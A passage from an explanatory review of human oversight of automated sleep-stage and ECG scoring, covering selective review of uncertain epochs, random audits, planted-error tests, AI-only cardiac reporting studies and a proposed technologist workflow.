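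|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousals | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Hypopneas | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Central apneas | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Obstructive apneas | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Oxygen drops | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Apnea–hypopnea index | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

However, the hospital's technologists did the review and also supplied half of the reference. For arousals and hypopneas, the software's unreviewed scoring was already fairly close to the outside technologist's and far from the hospital's. The review may partly have replaced one scoring style with another, and Choo and colleagues don't report whether it brought the scoring of these events closer to the outside technologist's. The gain for central apneas is more convincing, because the unreviewed scoring agreed about equally well with the hospital's and the outside technologist's.

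The index hardly changed, partly because mistaking a hypopnea for an apnea doesn't affect it. The patients also ranged from 0.3 to 134 events per hour, so the correlation can stay high even if a few people near a diagnostic threshold are misclassified.

Research assistants timed the work and found that manual scoring took 71 minutes per recording, while the software plus a thorough review took 32. Choo and colleagues recommend reviewing arousals and types of apnea closely, scanning the sleep stages with a focus on where sleep and REM sleep first occur, and ignoring oxygen drops. They expect this review to take about 15 minutes but did not test it.

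The paper also describes an incident outside the study that gives a good reason to keep looking at the signals. An export error labelled a recording as microvolts when the values were in volts. The software did not detect the error, although a technologist would have seen it easily.

In a full review, explanations of sleep stages add little if the software already agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Measurements beside a breathing event look more useful because the technologist could see how far the airflow fell, whether the effort to breathe continued, and which arousal made the software count the event. But the Singapore study tested only the review, not any explanation.

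### How software marks gray areas

Selective review needs a way to pick out the doubtful epochs. *Development of a human-computer collaborative sleep scoring system for polysomnography recordings* (Liang, Shih and colleagues, 2019) proposed that experts rescore only the epochs that a rule-based program rated as unreliable. *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support* (Kang, DeYoung and colleagues, 2021) used entropy for this, which is high when a model spreads its probabilities evenly over the sleep stages.

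Researchers in the Sleep Revolution project call the doubtful stretches gray areas. Their network, aSAGA, estimates the probability of each stage from several EEG and eye channels and averages the estimates. Rusanen, Jouan and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*, compared five ways to turn these probabilities into a measure of doubt. One of them, the coefficient of unalikeability, is

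doubt = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅²)

where each p is the probability of one stage. The result is the chance that two scorers would disagree if each picked a stage at random with those probabilities. For epoch 412, with 0.62 for N2, 0.19 for N3 and small values for the rest, it is 0.56.

Rusanen and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.6 when they compared the model's uncertainty with disagreement among scorers, so epoch 412 would not count as gray. An epoch split evenly between N2 and N3 would not count either, because two stages can never produce a value above 0.5. This helps explain why a median of only 2.4% of epochs were gray based on the votes of the ten Sleep Revolution scorers, even though all ten agreed on fewer than half of the epochs. A measure based on the gap between the two most likely stages would flag the even split.

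With the same cutoff, the model marked a median of 10.3% of epochs. It caught 61% of the scorers' gray areas among epochs that at least one scorer had labelled as uncertain, and 54% among the rest.

Rusanen and colleagues also tested how many of the model's errors a selective review could cover, using 56 recordings of people with sleep apnea. The most doubtful 40% of epochs contained just over 80% of the disagreements with the majority of five scorers. The model was 82% accurate, so an eight-hour night would have about 173 disagreements. Up to 35 would be among the 576 epochs that nobody reviewed.

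A laboratory also has to choose between flagging every epoch below a fixed confidence cutoff and flagging a fixed share of each night's epochs. With a cutoff, difficult recordings get more flags, but a model used on unfamiliar equipment may flag too much because its confidence is badly calibrated. A fixed share keeps the workload predictable but wastes time on easy nights and misses doubtful epochs on hard ones. Rusanen and colleagues prefer to let the technologist adjust the setting for each recording.

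An explanation for a flagged epoch should help the technologist choose between the competing sleep stages. *Evaluation of Automated Hypnogram Analysis on Multi-Scored Polysomnographies* describes software that shows both stages and their likelihoods when the likelihoods are close. Somnolyzer uses a traffic-light colour, which shows only the level of confidence.

Knowing why a label is uncertain would also help. *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep* distinguishes ambiguity in the recording from the scorer's or model's lack of knowledge. If a loose electrode makes the model's output uncertain, a technologist can often resolve the uncertainty using another channel. If the epoch is half N2 and half N3, a second look may only replace one defensible label with another. The aSAGA model doesn't separate these cases.

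### What three technologists gained

Holm and colleagues built aSAGA into the workflow of the technologists whose interviews appear earlier. A clustering program grouped the epochs by their pattern of stage probabilities and left a gap in the hypnogram wherever it predicted that scorers would disagree. Each technologist reviewed only these gaps in five recordings, and every epoch of a standard commercial autoscoring in five others. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of selective review from that of the different scoring program.

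In the table, κ measures agreement with ten people who had scored the same recordings earlier.

| Technologist | Minutes, every epoch | Minutes, gray areas only | κ, every epoch | κ, gray areas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, experienced | 30 | 21 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 2, experienced | 37 | 26 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 3, less experienced | 111 | 46 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The two experienced technologists swapped recordings between conditions, so averaging their results cancels out steady differences in their speed and in the difficulty of the recordings. They saved 10 minutes on average, or about 30%. The 65-minute saving that Holm and colleagues highlight in their abstract came from the third technologist, who was unusually slow in the full review. The technologists timed themselves.

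The abstract also mentions a gain in agreement of up to 0.17, but this applies only to the gray areas. For the third technologist, κ rose from 0.60 to 0.77 in these areas but fell over the whole night. The overall fall may be due to more disagreement in epochs that the technologist no longer checked. Holm and colleagues suspect instead that the recordings were harder, and with so few nights either explanation is possible.

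Rusanen and colleagues called for prospective tests in working clinics. ScoreCraft, the 2025 experiment by Holm and colleagues, doesn't fill this gap, because its technologists entered a stage for every epoch, so it can't show what happens to labels that nobody opens. Holm and colleagues also want longer studies of whether technologists score differently after months of working with suggestions.

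### How much of a night to review

Researchers have simulated selective review on a much larger scale using 8,832 recordings from the University Hospital in Bern. They trained U-Sleep, a sleep-staging network, on 19,578 recordings from public databases, then refined and tested it on the hospital's recordings. A second, smaller network learned to predict the probability U-Sleep gave the physician's label. If U-Sleep gave 0.62 to stage N2 and 0.19 to stage N3, and the physician chose N3, the second network should have predicted 0.19. A low prediction marked an epoch for review.

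More than 50 physicians had scored the familiar part of the data. For the unfamiliar part, the researchers held back recordings scored by two senior physicians, whose scoring neither network had seen. They then lowered the threshold for review in steps until agreement reached a κ of 0.90.

| Who scored the test recordings | κ before review | Share to review for κ of 0.90 | Epochs in an eight-hour night |
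|---|---|---|---|
| The familiar group of physicians | 0.76 | 25.6% | 246 |
| First senior physician | 0.79 | 18.8% | 180 |
| Second senior physician | 0.74 | 29.0% | 278 |

Even at a κ of 0.90, roughly 70 labels a night would differ from the physician's. The physician would have to review 45% to 50% of epochs to find 90% of the disagreements, and nearly 60% of epochs to find 95%.

These figures are close to a best case. In the simulation, the physician's existing label replaced the software's on every epoch selected for review. A real physician would see the software's suggestion and might accept it, or might score the epoch differently the second time. The target was one person's scoring, so another expert would not consider some of the changes corrections. The unfamiliar recordings came from the same hospital and were new only in who had scored them, so the results may not carry over to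 a clinic with different equipment.

Confidence may work better for choosing which recordings need attention. In Bern, a recording's average confidence correlated with the accuracy of its labels (0.67 to 0.74 across diagnoses in the familiar data). *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson’s disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* describes two recordings with low to moderate confidence where U-Sleep's labels agreed poorly with the original scorer's (κ of 0.26 and 0.32). When a second scorer reassessed them, κ rose by 0.24 and 0.23. Low confidence apparently marked two recordings that people also find hard to score consistently.

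### Errors the software is sure about

The main objection to selective review is that nobody sees a wrong label if the software is confident about it. The Bern researchers' example night has a stretch, about an hour and three-quarters in, where the software was confident but disagreed with the physician. They point out that doubtful epochs on either side might have drawn the physician's attention to it. That would not help with a confident error that has no doubtful epochs nearby.

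Both Sleep Revolution papers suggest using the reviewers' corrections to retrain the model. If reviewers correct only doubtful epochs, the new training data will include no corrections of the model's confident errors, and the model may keep making those errors.

One option is to audit a random sample of the labels that the software did not flag. There is a precedent in cytology, where the federal rule that limits daily slides also requires laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists report as negative, including some chosen at random. Suppose a sleep laboratory has someone score 20 unflagged epochs from each of 50 nights without seeing the software's labels. If 15 of the 1,000 labels are clearly wrong, the estimated error rate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 2.5%. At that rate, with 864 unflagged epochs a night, each report would contain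 about 13 clear errors.

Such an audit does little for the individual patient, because at an error rate of 1.5%, a sample of 20 epochs contains no error on about three nights in four. The audit is meant to show the laboratory whether the cutoff is safe and whether a software update has changed anything. The epochs should come from many nights, because errors within one recording often share a cause.

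A laboratory can test how well a technologist catches errors by changing some correct labels to plainly wrong ones and counting how many the technologist notices. If a technologist catches 70 out of 100, the true detection rate is probably between 60% and 78%. However, a planted error could reach a patient's report if the software fails to restore the correct label. Frequent planting also makes errors more common than usual, so the technologist may catch a larger share of them than in normal work. In selective review, planted errors test the technologist only if they are in flagged epochs, because nobody checks the others.

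Software can also flag labels that contradict a separate measurement, such as N3 with almost no slow waves, even when the model's confidence is high. A basic check of signal size might have caught the voltage error in Singapore. These checks only find mistakes of a kind someone has anticipated, so they don't replace random audits.

For some purposes, nobody needs to review the doubtful epochs. A preprint of the Parkinson's study, *Fully-automated sleep staging* (2026), kept only confidently labelled REM epochs, which raised specificity for REM sleep from 85% to 95.5%. Discarding the other epochs suits researchers who need a clean sample of REM sleep for measuring muscle activity, but it wouldn't work for counting breathing events over a whole night.

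### Sending results straight to the physician

The largest test of reviewing without a technician comes from heart monitoring. Patients wear a recorder for days or weeks, which produces far more data than a physician can read. In the screening trial *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, an algorithm proposed findings, and trained technicians reviewed them before the report went out.

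*Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepRhythmAI, a model that would make the technicians unnecessary. The model and 167 technicians analysed recordings from 14,606 patients, who wore the monitor for an average of 14 days. Panels of cardiologists then judged a sample of 5,235 events. The critical arrhythmias included long pauses in the heartbeat, complete heart block, at least 30 seconds of atrial fibrillation, and at least 10 seconds of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers of the heart.

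| | AI alone | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Critical arrhythmias found | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| Missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients | 3.2 | 44.3 |
| False alarms per 1,000 days of monitoring | 12 | 5 |
| Critical findings that were right | 71% | 83% |
| Ventricular tachycardia findings that were right | 27% | 68% |

Over 14 days, 1,000 patients would have about 168 false alarms with the AI and 70 with technicians. The AI would miss about 41 fewer diagnoses than the technicians, so there would be two to three extra false alarms for each additional diagnosis. Many physicians would accept that. But the false alarms are unevenly distributed, and nearly three-quarters of the AI's reports of ventricular tachycardia were wrong.

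When most patients don't have a condition, nearly all negative results will be right even if detection is mediocre. Johnson and colleagues consider AI-only analysis safe, and point out that 99.9% of its negative results were right, which exceeds the 99% benchmark for a blood test used to rule out serious heart problems. The technicians also met that benchmark, with 99.1%, while missing a fifth of the critical arrhythmias.

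The sample also came from events that the AI or a technician had found, so the study could not count arrhythmias that both missed. It compared the AI with technicians' own analysis, not with technicians who reviewed the AI's findings, as they did in AMALFI. Such a review might have removed many of the false alarms while keeping most of the extra diagnoses. The study therefore gives strong evidence that the AI misses less than technicians do, but weaker evidence that a laboratory should drop the review. Employees of Medicalgorithmics, which makes the model, co-wrote the study.

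When there is no technician, an explanation has to help the physician reject a false alarm. The best explanation for an arrhythmia is probably the stretch of heart trace itself, with some of the rhythm before and after it. No explanation can help with an arrhythmia that the software failed to report.

Direct reporting is harder to check in sleep medicine because the main result is an index, the number of events per hour of sleep. A physician can confirm a ten-second arrhythmia from one strip, but can't confirm an index of 15.4 without going through more than a hundred events. The report would need to show how much the index depends on borderline events. If a patient had 108 events in seven hours of sleep and 12 were borderline, the index would be 15.4 with them, indicating moderate sleep apnea, and 13.7 without them, indicating mild sleep apnea.

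Some researchers already use unreviewed sleep scoring as a reference for other software. *Autonomic arousal detection and cardio-respiratory sleep staging* used Somnolyzer's stages, arousals and breathing events as the ground truth to test a home device, so a device that made the same mistakes as Somnolyzer would do well.

### A proposed design for one sleep study

Nobody has tested the design proposed below as a whole. The patient slept for seven hours of an eight-hour recording and had 108 events, which gives an index of 15.4 events per hour. The technologist sees every epoch, because much of the clearance wording calls for this and because selective review misses errors the AI made with high confidence. But the technologist spends most of the time on doubtful epochs and on events that could change the diagnosis.

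Before the review, the software checks the units and channels and reports its average confidence for the night. If the average is unusually low, the technologist scores the recording without suggestions. The voltage error in Singapore and the link between average confidence and accuracy in Bern support this step. Each laboratory would have to set its own limit for low confidence.

On every epoch, the technologist sees the raw signals, the stage label and the event marks, but no highlighted evidence or confidence score. Explaining every label barely helped the Korean technicians, and boxes on chest X-rays made physicians quicker to agree with advice, whether it was right or wrong. Technologists may still take the absence of a warning as a sign that the label is right.

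The software flags about 10% of the epochs, roughly the share that aSAGA marked. It selects epochs where the gap between the two leading stages is small, such as an even split between N2 and N3. It also flags the first epochs of sleep and of REM sleep, where review helped in Singapore, and any label that contradicts a simple measurement. Each flagged epoch shows both stages and the measurement that separates them, such as the amount of slow waves for N2 and N3. This avoids a weakness of the Korean tool, which showed only evidence relevant to its chosen label.

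A separate event list contains every central apnea and every hypopnea that counts only because of an arousal, say 40 events for this patient. It shows the fall in airflow, the breathing effort, the oxygen level and the arousal beside each event. Choo and colleagues found the largest gains from review among these kinds of event, although the hospital's own scoring habits may account for some of those gains. The list matters a great deal for this patient because removing four events would take the index below 15.

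Heat maps, similar cases and written reasons appear only on request. Kraft and colleagues' scorers took much longer when they had to read explanations, and the hurried cytotechnologists in Indianapolis skipped every optional step. These displays are better kept for disputes and teaching.

For 20 epochs chosen at random from the whole night, the software hides its label and any flag until the technologist has entered a stage. This makes the audit part of routine work. Because the epochs come from the whole night, a missing label isn't a sign of low confidence. Once a month, the laboratory also adds an old recording with planted errors to the queue. The patient's report went out long ago, so a missed error can't harm anyone. The evidence for adding these recordings is indirect and comes from the study that inserted known mammograms into a breast-screening service.

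The log records the software version, the original label and confidence, the final label, and the technologist's answers on hidden and planted epochs. It also records which signals the technologist had on screen, for how long, and which explanations they opened. It includes the version because updates can change the labels, and the answers on planted errors because viewing times alone are ambiguous.

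| Part of the review | Number | Assumed time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged epochs | 846 | 1 second | 14 min |
| Flagged epochs | 94 | 8 seconds | 13 min |
| Epochs with hidden labels | 20 | 5 seconds | 2 min |
| Listed events | 40 | 10 seconds | 7 min |

The total is about 35 minutes. The one-second estimate is based on the Korean technician's description of scoring an easy epoch, and at that speed a person will catch only obvious errors. The design would take about as long as the thorough review in Singapore, so a laboratory would adopt it to make better use of the half hour rather than to save time. If only 25 minutes are available, the technologist should first check fewer of the flagged stages, while still checking the first sleep and REM epochs, because the Singapore reviewers changed more than a hundred stage labels a night and improved very few.
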